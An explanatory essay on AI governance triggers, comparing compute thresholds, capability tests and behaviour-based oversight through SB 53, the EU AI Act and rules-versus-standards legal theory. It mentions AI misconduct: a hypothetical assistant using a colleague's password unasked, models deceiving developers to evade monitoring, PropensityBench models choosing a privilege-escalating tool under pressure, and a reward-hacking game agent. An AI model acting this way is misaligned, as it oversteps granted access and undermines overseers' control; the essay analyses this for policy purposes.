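# Should AI oversight hinge on capability thresholds or on observed behaviour?

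## What sets off AI oversight: capability, compute, labels and behaviour

Governments and AI companies oversee some AI systems more closely than others. A program that sorts holiday photographs may face only ordinary consumer law, while the developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models may have to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report accidents to a public office. The people who write AI laws and company safety policies disagree about how to decide which systems should face extra duties. Some want to set a threshold in advance, based on the amount of computation used in training, a score on tests of dangerous ability, or an official finding that a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Others want oversight to depend on how systems behave, through rules of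 conduct, incident reports and liability for harm.

Two hypothetical models show how the approaches differ. The first is the most capable its developer has ever built. It scores very well on tests of hacking and biology, and in a year of use it has done nothing that anyone objected to. The second is smaller, cheaper and well behind the best models. During an office task, it found a file locked, came across a colleague's password and used it without asking. A capability threshold would subject the first model to closer oversight and may well miss the second, while a test of behaviour would do the reverse. Both choices are defensible. The first model could do far more damage if its behaviour changed or a criminal got hold of it, so waiting for misconduct might mean waiting for a disaster. The second model's use of the password is evidence that it will cross a boundary that stands in its way.

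### The trigger and the duty

A trigger is the fact that brings a system or a company under a set of duties. People often argue about the trigger and the duties at once. Someone who wants to "regulate behaviour, not compute" may want a different trigger, so that the law covers different models, or may only want different duties for the same models.

A law can combine a compute threshold with duties that depend on behaviour. California's Senate Bill 53 (full text in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but some of its main duties depend on what models do. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent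 risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If the first of the two imaginary models passed the 10^26 threshold, its developer must publish a report on it at release, however well it behaves. The second model falls below the threshold, so its developer does not have to report the password incident to California, and would not have to report a much graver one. Under the law, reports about smaller models are "encouraged, but not required".

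In the European Union, training compute largely determines which developers are subject to the rules on systemic risk, and model behaviour helps determine how thoroughly they must assess that risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the Act, then asks them to test their models at trigger points that they define themselves, such as a date or a stage of development. They must also monitor each model after release and take serious incidents into account, and the results can lead them to widen the risk assessment or repeat it in full.

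### What can serve as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that compute is practical to use because developers can estimate it before they start training and others can verify it. The Institute also points out that compute is only an indirect measure of risk, since it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

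A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured by tests, above which extra duties apply. A law or company policy can set several such levels, called capability tiers, each with its own safeguards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, described a capability trigger in words, as strong performance on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as making it substantially easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. The Institute for Law & AI sees two difficulties with such triggers. Good tests of a general-purpose model are notoriously hard to build, and a developer usually cannot run them until the model exists. The threshold can therefore govern a model's release much more easily than its training.

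An AGI designation is a formal finding that a system counts as artificial general intelligence, and the finding itself triggers legal or contractual effects. EU law already gives the Commission a roughly similar power, though its criteria don't mention AGI. The Commission can decide on its own initiative that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

A behaviour-based standard is any requirement or trigger that depends on what a system does, in tests or in use, and its drafters have to choose which evidence counts. Testers may see a model misbehave before release, before anyone is harmed, though the model may act differently outside the test. Users or the developer may see it misbehave in service, if they happen to be looking. Or the first sign may be the harm itself, which is hard to dispute but comes too late for the people who suffered it. The boundary between a test and the real world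 has also blurred. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. California took a narrow approach to evidence in SB 53, under which a model's deception of its developer does not count as a reportable incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

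Entity-based regulation, the last candidate, is triggered by features of the developer, such as revenue or spending, rather than features of the model. SB 53 uses this as a second step after its compute threshold. Developers above that threshold must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk if they and their affiliates had combined annual revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, but it does identify companies that can afford the work.

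### Bright lines, standards and bad fits

Part of this dispute resembles an older legal distinction between bright-line rules and standards. The lawmaker fixes the content of a bright-line rule in advance, as with a speed limit or a threshold of 10^26 operations, so applying it takes little judgment. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, gets its content when a regulator or a court applies it to the facts. Compute thresholds are bright lines and many conduct rules are standards, but a rule about behaviour can also be a bright line, and a rule about capability can be a standard. "Report every death within 15 days" depends on what happened in the world and takes little judgment to apply, whereas "high-impact capabilities", the phrase in the EU's AI Act, concerns ability and leaves plenty to judge.

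A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not pose the problem it is meant to address, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Two drafts of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, each guarded against one of these faults. As the Institute for Law & AI recounts, the May 2024 draft covered a model if its training passed 10^26 operations *or* used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second condition guarded against under-inclusion by covering strong models that later, more efficient methods might produce with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final text dropped that condition and required newly trained models to exceed both 10^26 operations *and* a training cost of $100 million. The cost condition guarded against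 over-inclusion because, as computing got cheaper, it would have exempted models that passed the operations threshold but cost less to train. Both drafts would have covered much the same models when they took effect, but the scope of the first would have widened over time while that of the second narrowed.

### Capability and propensity

A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The strong model in the opening example can break into computers but, so far as anyone has seen, has little propensity to do so.

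It is hard to measure a model's tendency to break rules without also measuring its capability, because a model that never breaks a rule may simply not know how. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by giving a model a task and two simulated tools that could both complete it. One tool was safe and the other broke a rule, for instance by seizing access rights it should not have. The researchers told the model that both tools reached the same result and warned it about the damage the harmful one would cause. The safe tool then kept returning errors, while the researchers added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Calling either tool took the same skill, so the model's choice reflected its tendency.

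Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a propensity score of 79.0% on the benchmark, which measures how readily a model picks the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the tool's name made clear that it forced an escalation of privileges. Its score rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the tool a bland name about enabling direct log access but left its function and the warnings unchanged. Both models date from 2025, so the figures matter less now than the method. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability had little to do with its propensity score. If this holds for newer models, a capability threshold would be a poor way to sort models by how they behave. Capability still matters, because the experiment gave every model a dangerous power that it might lack outside the laboratory, and a model with a high propensity score can do only limited harm without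 such a power.

Capabilities and propensities also call for different kinds of rules. A single threshold can mark off a dangerous capability such as weapons design, because more skill is always worse. A propensity can be either too weak or too strong. On risk aversion, for example, a very timid assistant refuses harmless work, and a very bold one takes chances with other people's money. The scoring method that Romero and colleagues use gives each test item a range on a scale from −3 to +3. A system should succeed on the item if its own position falls within that range and nothing else affects the result. A rule based on such a trait would need both a lower and an upper limit. Otherwise, it would have to list forbidden acts instead.

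The science of measuring propensities is also younger. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that testers have worked mostly on capability, and that most existing measures of propensity are simple tallies of some bias or tendency. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, attributes this to the difficulty of building realistic tests. Regulators have still started to ask about propensities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code requires developers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they identify risks. The law firm BCLP lists some of the code's examples, including "lawlessness" and misalignment with human intent. Developers must examine these once a model is already in the systemic-risk class.

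### What twenty jurisdictions actually regulate

Schwab and colleagues counted lawmakers' choices so far across 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Korea, India and Brazil, up to 30 July 2026. They excluded military rules, and they also excluded the United States and China because they wanted only places that host no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The count therefore describes how governments deal with models built in other countries.

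The collection contains 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a particular use of AI, 24 forbid a capability however it is used, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome regardless of design or intent. About half of the use bans are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. Ten of the capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, where nearly all the AI rules in the collection are non-binding. None of the 127 prohibitions states a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

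The ninety use bans address what a person or company does with a system, so they should not be counted as support for oversight based on a model's observed behaviour. Schwab and colleagues note that legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons. A use ban does little about an AI office assistant that takes a password when nobody asked it to. Prohibitions are also duties, so counting them does not show what brings a model under the rules.

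The definitions are the better evidence of what triggers oversight. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or some part of it, and fifteen of those rely only on whether a system fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and Korea add a measurable property of the model and a power to designate it. In Korea, a model must meet a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and two further conditions, one about the state of the art and one about severity. The most common trigger in the sample is therefore a written description such as "generative AI", which neither supporters of capability thresholds nor supporters of observed behaviour argue for.

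Provisions for detecting bad behaviour are also sparse. Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions name nobody to detect a breach. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, but ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. In the sample, only EU law currently imposes a binding duty on model developers to report such incidents. No instrument requires anyone to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the borrowed password caused no harm, no binding AI rule in the survey would require the office or the developer to tell anyone.

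## What legal scholars say about bright-line rules and flexible standards

Lawyers were debating bright-line rules and flexible standards long before frontier AI models existed. Many of the arguments legislators now make about a threshold of 10^26 operations first arose in disputes over contracts, speed limits and the age of majority. Each of these older arguments depends on premises that may not hold for AI.

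### Certainty, discretion and the "bad man"

Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) gathered the arguments lawyers had found persuasive for rules and for standards. He described legal tests by how mechanically an official can apply them, a quality he called "formal realizability". The age of majority has a high degree of it, since the official needs only a birth date. A standard such as good faith or due care has little, because the judge must find out what happened and then weigh it against the goal stated in the standard.

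Lawyers have long said that mechanical tests restrain officials and give citizens certainty. If the only question is whether a training run passed 10^26 operations, an official has little room to favour a friendly company or treat a critic harshly. The company can also work out the answer before it starts training.

The drawback of a bright-line rule is that it fits its purpose poorly. Kennedy gave the example of a law that denies immature people the power to make contracts because they lack free will. An age limit of 21 excludes some people who have good judgment and admits others who have none. He saw this as arbitrariness that the law requires of its officials, since a judge who can see that a 20-year-old is mature must still treat her as a minor. Legislators who choose the age limit are betting that judges would do worse if they had to assess each person's free will.

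Rules have a further weakness when the aim is to deter wrongdoing. A "bad man" can "walk the line", staying just inside the words of a rule while doing what its drafters wanted to stop. A vague standard makes such a person nervous, which helps deter him. Defenders of rules reply that a vague standard also deters useful conduct, and that a heavy penalty that may never come can deter less than a mild one that almost certainly will. Kennedy also recorded a subtler reply, that a clear rule lets potential victims see when they need to protect themselves. Buyers who know that the law won't protect them from a seller who keeps quiet about defects will inspect the goods. Similarly, a hospital that knows its supplier's model falls below a compute threshold can tell that the threshold has triggered no extra scrutiny of the model, and can run its own tests.

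How well a rule works also depends on who must follow it. Kennedy contrasted dealers on produce exchanges, who handle exact legal forms with ease, with poor consumers, who may never learn that the forms exist. Frontier developers are much more like the dealers. They employ lawyers and will know where any line falls, which helps them comply but equally helps them go as close to the line as the rule allows.

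Several narrow rules can create more uncertainty than one broad rule. If the law sets different ages for voting, drinking, driving and contracting, people will dispute which age governs a borderline case. A policy with separate capability thresholds for biology, hacking and autonomous action could cause similar disputes over a model that uses a little of each capability.

### Why a rule binds when it misfires

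Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains what makes a line work as a rule. For Schauer, a rule begins as a generalisation. A restaurant owner who has had trouble with a customer's dog puts up a "no dogs" sign, believing that dogs annoy diners. This is usually true, but a guide dog asleep under a table annoys nobody, and the sign doesn't cover a customer who shouts. The generalisation becomes a rule when the staff apply it even where it doesn't fit. If the waiter asked each time whether this dog would bother anyone, he would be applying the purpose behind the sign and treating the sign only as a reminder of it.

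Schauer called this quality entrenchment, and it comes in degrees. California's SB 53 has a deeply entrenched compute threshold, since a smaller model stays outside the law even after a grave incident. The EU's threshold is less entrenched, because it only creates a presumption and the Commission can also designate models below it.

Schauer argues for following a rule even in a case where it plainly fails, because the people who would otherwise decide make mistakes, have interests of their own, and are often most confident when they are wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows his comparison between "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". Some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some below it is dangerous, but drivers can follow the number and police can enforce it. An instruction to drive safely leaves drivers to judge for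 themselves whether they are doing so.

Schauer also saw that a lawmaker has good reason to want people to follow a rule every time, while a person facing a case where the rule gives the wrong result has good reason to depart from it. A developer convinced that its model is harmless will be tempted to treat the duties above a threshold as a formality, and one with a worrying model below the threshold can truthfully tell its investors that it has complied with the law.

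### Counting both kinds of error

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose developers release 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, meaning that a fully informed legislator would want them under closer oversight. Nobody knows in advance which ten. The legislature sets a threshold that covers 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
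| Above the line | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Below the line | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The line is over-inclusive because it covers 22 models that pose no special danger, and under-inclusive because it misses two that do. A critic can say that 73% of the covered models do not need the extra oversight, and a supporter can reply that the line catches 80% of the dangerous models. Both are right, because the first figure is a share of the covered models and the second is a share of the dangerous ones.

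The line does help predict which models are dangerous. A model picked at random from the 100 has a 10% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 27% for a model above the line and about 3% for one below it. That difference would be a weak basis for banning the 30 models above the line, but a fairly good one for deciding which models to examine first.

Whether 22 needless inclusions are too many, and so where the threshold belongs, depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. If coverage means publishing a report and naming a contact for incidents, the waste is small. If it means a six-month delay before release, legislators would probably want a higher threshold, and would have to accept that it may miss more of the dangerous models. If a lower threshold covered 60 models and caught nine of the ten dangerous ones, the 30 extra inclusions would catch one more dangerous model.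 That would be worthwhile only if the harm prevented by catching it outweighed the burden of the duties on all 30.

### Settling the law before or after the act

Counting errors leaves out the cost of running each system. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared those costs and treated the choice as whether to settle the law's content before or after people act. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what they may do and for whoever judges them later.

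Suppose a rule about releasing AI models costs $5 million more to write than a standard would, but saves $200,000 in legal advice, expert evidence and hearings each time someone has to decide whether a release complies. The savings cover the extra cost after 25 decisions.

Now suppose that the rule fits its purpose more crudely than a standard, and that the resulting mistakes cost $120,000 per decision on average. The net saving falls to $80,000. Dividing $5 million by $80,000 gives 62.5, so the rule comes out ahead only at the 63rd decision. In general, the break-even number is

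N = F ÷ (s − e)

where F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving per decision and e is the added error per decision. If e is as large as s, the rule never recovers its cost, however often people use it.

Kaplow also separated the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule can run to hundreds of pages, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. The $120,000 error cost therefore comes from the rule's simplicity, and a lawmaker can reduce it by spending more on drafting. If another $3 million of drafting halved the error cost to $60,000, the rule would break even at the 58th decision (8,000,000 ÷ 140,000 ≈ 57.1), slightly sooner than the simpler version. A legislature can also spend too little on drafting. Copying the 10^26 threshold from another jurisdiction's law costs almost nothing, which makes F very small, but the number may fit badly.

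### What changes when the subject is frontier AI

Few companies train frontier models, and each releases only a few a year, which favours standards on Kaplow's reasoning. If six companies each released four models a year, regulators would face 24 decisions a year. The simple rule in the example would then take more than two and a half years to recover its cost, and it would have to stay accurate throughout. A speed limit, by contrast, governs millions of journeys, so the cost of setting it hardly matters.

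That conclusion rests on counting only the frontier releases, so it suits the duties the law imposes better than the trigger that determines who is covered. Far more companies train or adapt models than will ever be covered, and all of them need to know whether the law applies to them. If the trigger were "models that pose a serious risk to public safety", many would have to pay for a legal opinion. If it is 10^26 operations, nearly all can answer in a minute. The trigger may have to be applied in thousands of cases even if the duties apply to two dozen releases, so the same reasoning about the number of cases can support a fixed trigger with flexible duties.

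Having few cases also weakens standards in one respect. Kennedy observed that judges who apply a standard tend to produce a growing collection of narrower rules, each tied to particular facts. "Reasonable care" in driving is fairly clear today because courts have applied it to so many crashes. With only a handful of AI cases, a standard might be easy to write but remain vague for years.

The risk of severe or irreversible harm is a reason to settle duties in advance. If a court explains what reasonable care required only after a disaster, the explanation comes too late for the victims. The prospect of damages may not deter enough either, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose that leaving a duty unsettled adds a one in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster at each release. The expected loss is $10 million per release, so a rule that removed the extra risk would repay its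 $5 million drafting cost the first time anyone followed it.

The calculation assumes that the lawmaker knows which precautions work and which models need them. If the lawmaker is wrong, severe harm counts against the rule. In the 100-model example, if each needless inclusion costs $100,000 and each missed dangerous model costs $4.9 million, errors cost $12 million in total, or $120,000 per model, the figure used above. If a missed model costs $49 million instead, the average error cost rises to about $1 million per model. This is five times what the rule saves on each decision, so the rule never breaks even.

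Even this result assumes that the standard is applied without mistakes. A standard that a court applies only after an accident might fail to catch three dangerous models in time, while the rule misses two. The rule would then be better, and its advantage would grow with the severity of the harm. Once the possible harm is large enough, the costs of drafting and litigation hardly matter, and the better approach is the one that catches more dangerous models before they do damage.

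A regulator could also act early without a bright line. It could review each model before release under a standard, such as whether the model's safeguards are "adequate". The risk of irreversible harm justifies a fixed threshold only with a further premise, for instance that the regulator lacks the skill to judge individual models, or that companies would wear it down case by case.

Kennedy linked the preference for rigid rules to individualism and the preference for standards to altruism, and he denied that a neutral calculation of satisfactions could resolve the conflict between them. His doubt applies to the dollar figures above, because two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about how much weight to give a missed model, if one thinks that companies may take risks in pursuit of progress and the other thinks that they owe strangers special care.

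### Softening the edges

*Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how rules can fail in practice. Circumstances change and make a rule outdated. Clever people follow its wording while defeating its purpose, and there is evidence of this in AI too. Officials who find a rule intolerable may also quietly stop enforcing it, which means they still exercise discretion, but out of public view. An agency embarrassed that its threshold covered a harmless model might do the same.

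Sunstein suggested letting officials and citizens soften a rule openly, through procedures that everyone accepts as legitimate. Drafters of AI laws have tried versions of this. President Biden's executive order used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, which it was to update regularly. The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the compute figure starting in 2027, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that only a new statute could have changed the bill's $100 million cost condition.

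Sunstein also suggested rules that allocate rights or responsibilities and leave the outcome to private choice. The catastrophic-risk plans that SB 53 requires partly fit this description, because the law fixes the duty but leaves much of each plan's content to the developer.

None of this amounts to a general preference for standards. In *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) criticised judges who decide each case narrowly on its own facts, because such rulings leave everyone else with a great deal to decide and may produce more errors. He concluded that a general preference for narrow rulings is no easier to defend than a general preference for rules.

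Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, puts much more faith in general standards. He argues that the existing law of negligence, fraud, contract and defamation can already handle most of what AI will do, and that judges should develop it case by case. In his view, legislators cannot learn enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules, large companies will shape whatever rules they write, and slow procedures will keep bad rules in place. These objections apply to any law written specially for AI, including one based on behaviour, such as a duty to report when a model deceives its developer. His alternative also needs a steady supply of cases and harms small enough to learn from. The harms in his historical examples, such as elevators, comic books and video games, were small enough, but those of an AI-assisted epidemic would not be.

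Adam Kolber's *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) addresses a different defect, the sudden jump in legal consequences. Kolber calls a law smooth if a small change in the facts leads to a small change in the legal result, and bumpy if the result stays the same and then changes sharply. Under SB 53, training a model with 0.99 × 10^26 operations triggers no duties, while training one with 1.01 × 10^26 triggers several, although the two models may be almost identical in use. A second jump comes when the developer's annual revenue passes $500 million.

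Flexible standards can be bumpy too. A driver who is just careful enough pays nothing after a crash, while a driver who is slightly careless pays for all the damage. A law that made developers pay for whatever harm their models caused, careful or not, would be smooth, since the payment would rise with the harm. Making a compute threshold less rigid would therefore not necessarily remove the jump in duties. To remove it, lawmakers would have to increase the duties gradually, perhaps by requiring more hours of outside testing as training compute increases.

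Kolber acknowledged that jumps are simple to administer and give clear notice. Some duties are also hard to divide into degrees, since a developer either gets permission to release a model or does not. For duties that do come in degrees, such as testing, reporting and security, a smoother law would reduce the incentive to stop just short of a threshold. It would also make the threshold's exact position less important, which is useful when nobody is sure where it should be.

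### When the proxy comes apart from the purpose

Every threshold discussed so far uses something measurable as a proxy for something that matters more. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The name comes from technical research on AI safety, where a similar failure occurs when an AI system is rewarded for something other than what its designers want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that racing well would earn them. The system learned that it could score more by circling in one spot and repeatedly collecting the same bonuses, while crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

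Bright-line rules are more likely to cover too much or too little when they govern new technology, because drafters have to guess what will come next. In 1992 the US Congress wrote an elaborate law on digital home recording, expecting digital audio tape to become a household standard. Its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When an early MP3 player arrived, a federal appeals court found that the law did not cover it, although the court recognised that its ruling would deprive the statute of most of its effect. In 2011 Nevada defined a driverless car too broadly. The definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

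American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for today's compute thresholds. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and it defined "supercomputer" by the number of operations a machine could perform per second. In 1991 the limit was 195 million. Ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding it, so officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then, buyers could link cheap uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept controls based on this measure until 2006.

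As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a compute threshold for AI can end up covering too many harmless models and too few dangerous ones. The drafters of SB 1047 tried to guard against both problems. In the 100-model example, the same threshold might later cover 50 models but only five of the ten dangerous ones.

Compute is also only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a definition with nested proxies is particularly likely to drift from its purpose, and the errors can multiply. Suppose nine in ten dangerous models are highly capable, and eight in ten highly capable models exceed the compute threshold. If highly capable dangerous models exceed it at the same rate as other highly capable models, and no less capable dangerous models do, the threshold catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of dangerous models.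 Testing capability directly would remove the error from using compute as a proxy, but not the gap between capability and risk, which arises partly from a model's propensities.

Rules about conduct can fail in the same way. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it made it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work against company policy, and courts spent years narrowing it. Behaviour in a safety test is likewise a proxy for behaviour in use, and the number of reported incidents is a proxy for the number that happened. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser (2026) lists safety audits among the measures that now shape how companies develop AI, and observes that such measures become less reliable under pressure to do well on them. Gasser also thinks it is a mistake to treat each failure as a local fault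 that a better test will fix.

The simplest remedy in the misspecification article is to do without a proxy where possible. For example, the Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, simply makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal. Where lawmakers need a proxy, the article recommends writing the rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can interpret the proxy in that light. This helps with cases the drafters did not foresee, but it gives up some of what Schauer valued in rules, because developers can rely less on the number as courts become freer to look past it to the purpose.

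The article's other main remedies are regular review and quick revision. Revision can be quick. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its export controls to chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the earlier version, and put the change into effect in less than a week. But each revision costs money and disrupts people who planned around the old threshold. In the break-even example, with 24 decisions a year and the cruder fit, a threshold has to last about two years and seven months to recover $5 million in drafting costs. The supercomputer limits lasted about three years, then two, then three again, and in 2000 the government changed the limit three times.

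## The case for training-compute thresholds

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted training-compute thresholds. Defenders of these laws accept that compute is a rough guide to danger, but argue that a regulator can use it earlier, more cheaply and with less dispute than any other available measure. The thresholds will need changing, as the performance limits in American export controls on supercomputers repeatedly did, and each law provides for some kind of review.

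### How to count training compute

A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. To process one token, a computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

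where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. With the same number of parameters, the model would stay under the EU threshold if it were trained on fewer than about 4.2 trillion tokens, and would cross the American one at about 42 trillion.

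Some models are "sparse", meaning that only a fraction of their parameters are active for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. A sparse model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text, which is below both thresholds.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. If 16,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the example run would take about 65 days. The two methods use different records, so an inspector can check one against the other.

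The answer also depends on which stages of training count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers have no agreed standard for what to include. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU's count is cumulative and includes later fine-tuning on narrower data and computation used to generate artificial training data. The state laws count the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If the developer of the example model followed its first run with reinforcement learning that took 7 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26, just over the state threshold, although neither stage exceeds it alone.

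### Why compute appeals to regulators

As developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve called a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a pass-or-fail score can jump while the underlying error falls steadily. The Institute's article argues that pass or fail is still often what matters in practice, as with whether a driverless car crashes.

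Sudden jumps in ability make compute a worse predictor of any particular ability, but they also give regulators a reason to use compute thresholds. Testers can look only for dangers someone has thought of, and it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. An unusually large training run is a reason to expect new abilities, so it can justify closer scrutiny before anyone knows exactly what to look for.

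Developers can also estimate compute before training, but they can't fully test a model until it is finished. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that a model's effects on the public can be measured only after release. The delay matters for duties that apply during training, such as security. If criminals copied the model at that stage, a later finding that it was dangerous would come too late to prevent the theft.

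New York's law depends on companies knowing in advance how much computing power they will use. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), treats a company as a "frontier developer" once it has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The law could hardly rely on a company's intentions if the trigger were a test score that nobody could predict.

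Outsiders can check a compute figure more easily than a judgment about capability. Cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hour, and a few large providers hold much of this information. By contrast, two competent teams assessing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may choose different tests and disagree. If the threshold depended on the result, a small difference in method could decide whether the law applied.

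This advantage depends on someone outside the developer seeing the records. Bommasani and colleagues say only that compute "may be" verifiable by those who run or monitor computing facilities. They also warn that a rule can have little effect if each company decides whether it is covered, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York. A law that relied entirely on developers' reports would still have a clear test but would lose much of the benefit of an independent check.

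Staying under a compute threshold also has a drawback for developers, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, considers whether a company might instead hide a large run by spreading it across many sites. It argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. A more realistic worry than a secret frontier model is that developers near the threshold will use creative accounting to stay under it.

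Finally, compute thresholds spare small developers from regulation because large training runs are expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and researchers estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million. A company that can pay for such a run can also pay for safety testing. A university laboratory or a start-up working with smaller models falls outside the law without applying for an exemption. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, though the state laws partly compensate by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

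### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many critics' objection that a large model can be harmless and a small one dangerous, and most do not want compute to settle whether a developer may release a model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (around autumn 2024) proposed a two-stage system. Regulators would set a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and regulators would restrict a model only if the tests found any. If a whole generation of models proved safe, regulators could raise the threshold.

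The proposal targets what the article calls "anticipated" risks, those from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias or sexual images made without consent, which smaller models can cause today. The proposal also depended on the most capable language models remaining the ones trained with the most compute. New models that did more of their computation while answering questions were already weakening that link.

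Using a threshold as a filter can save money on testing. In the earlier example of 100 models, the threshold covers 30, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. Suppose thorough testing costs $500,000 per model and never gives a wrong result. Testing all 100 models would cost $50 million and find all ten. Testing only the 30 above the threshold would cost $15 million and find eight, at a little under $2 million each. Finding the other two would cost a further $35 million, or $17.5 million each.

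In practice, far more than 70 small models would fall below the threshold. If there were 3,000, and still only two were dangerous, finding those two would cost $1.5 billion. Testing every new model would mean thousands of evaluations of models nobody expects to be dangerous, and Transformer argues that the expense would put many start-ups out of business and leave the market to the largest companies.

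Including too many models does little harm under this system, since the developers of the 22 harmless models above the threshold pay for tests and then release their models as planned. But the filter exempts the two dangerous models below the threshold before anyone has examined them.

One partial remedy is a lower threshold for a particular field. President Biden's executive order lowered its threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Specialised models of this kind can be dangerous with a thousandth of the training compute. The Institute for Law & AI's article describes practical difficulties here too: outsiders may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and some specialised models may need so little compute that no threshold would be practical.

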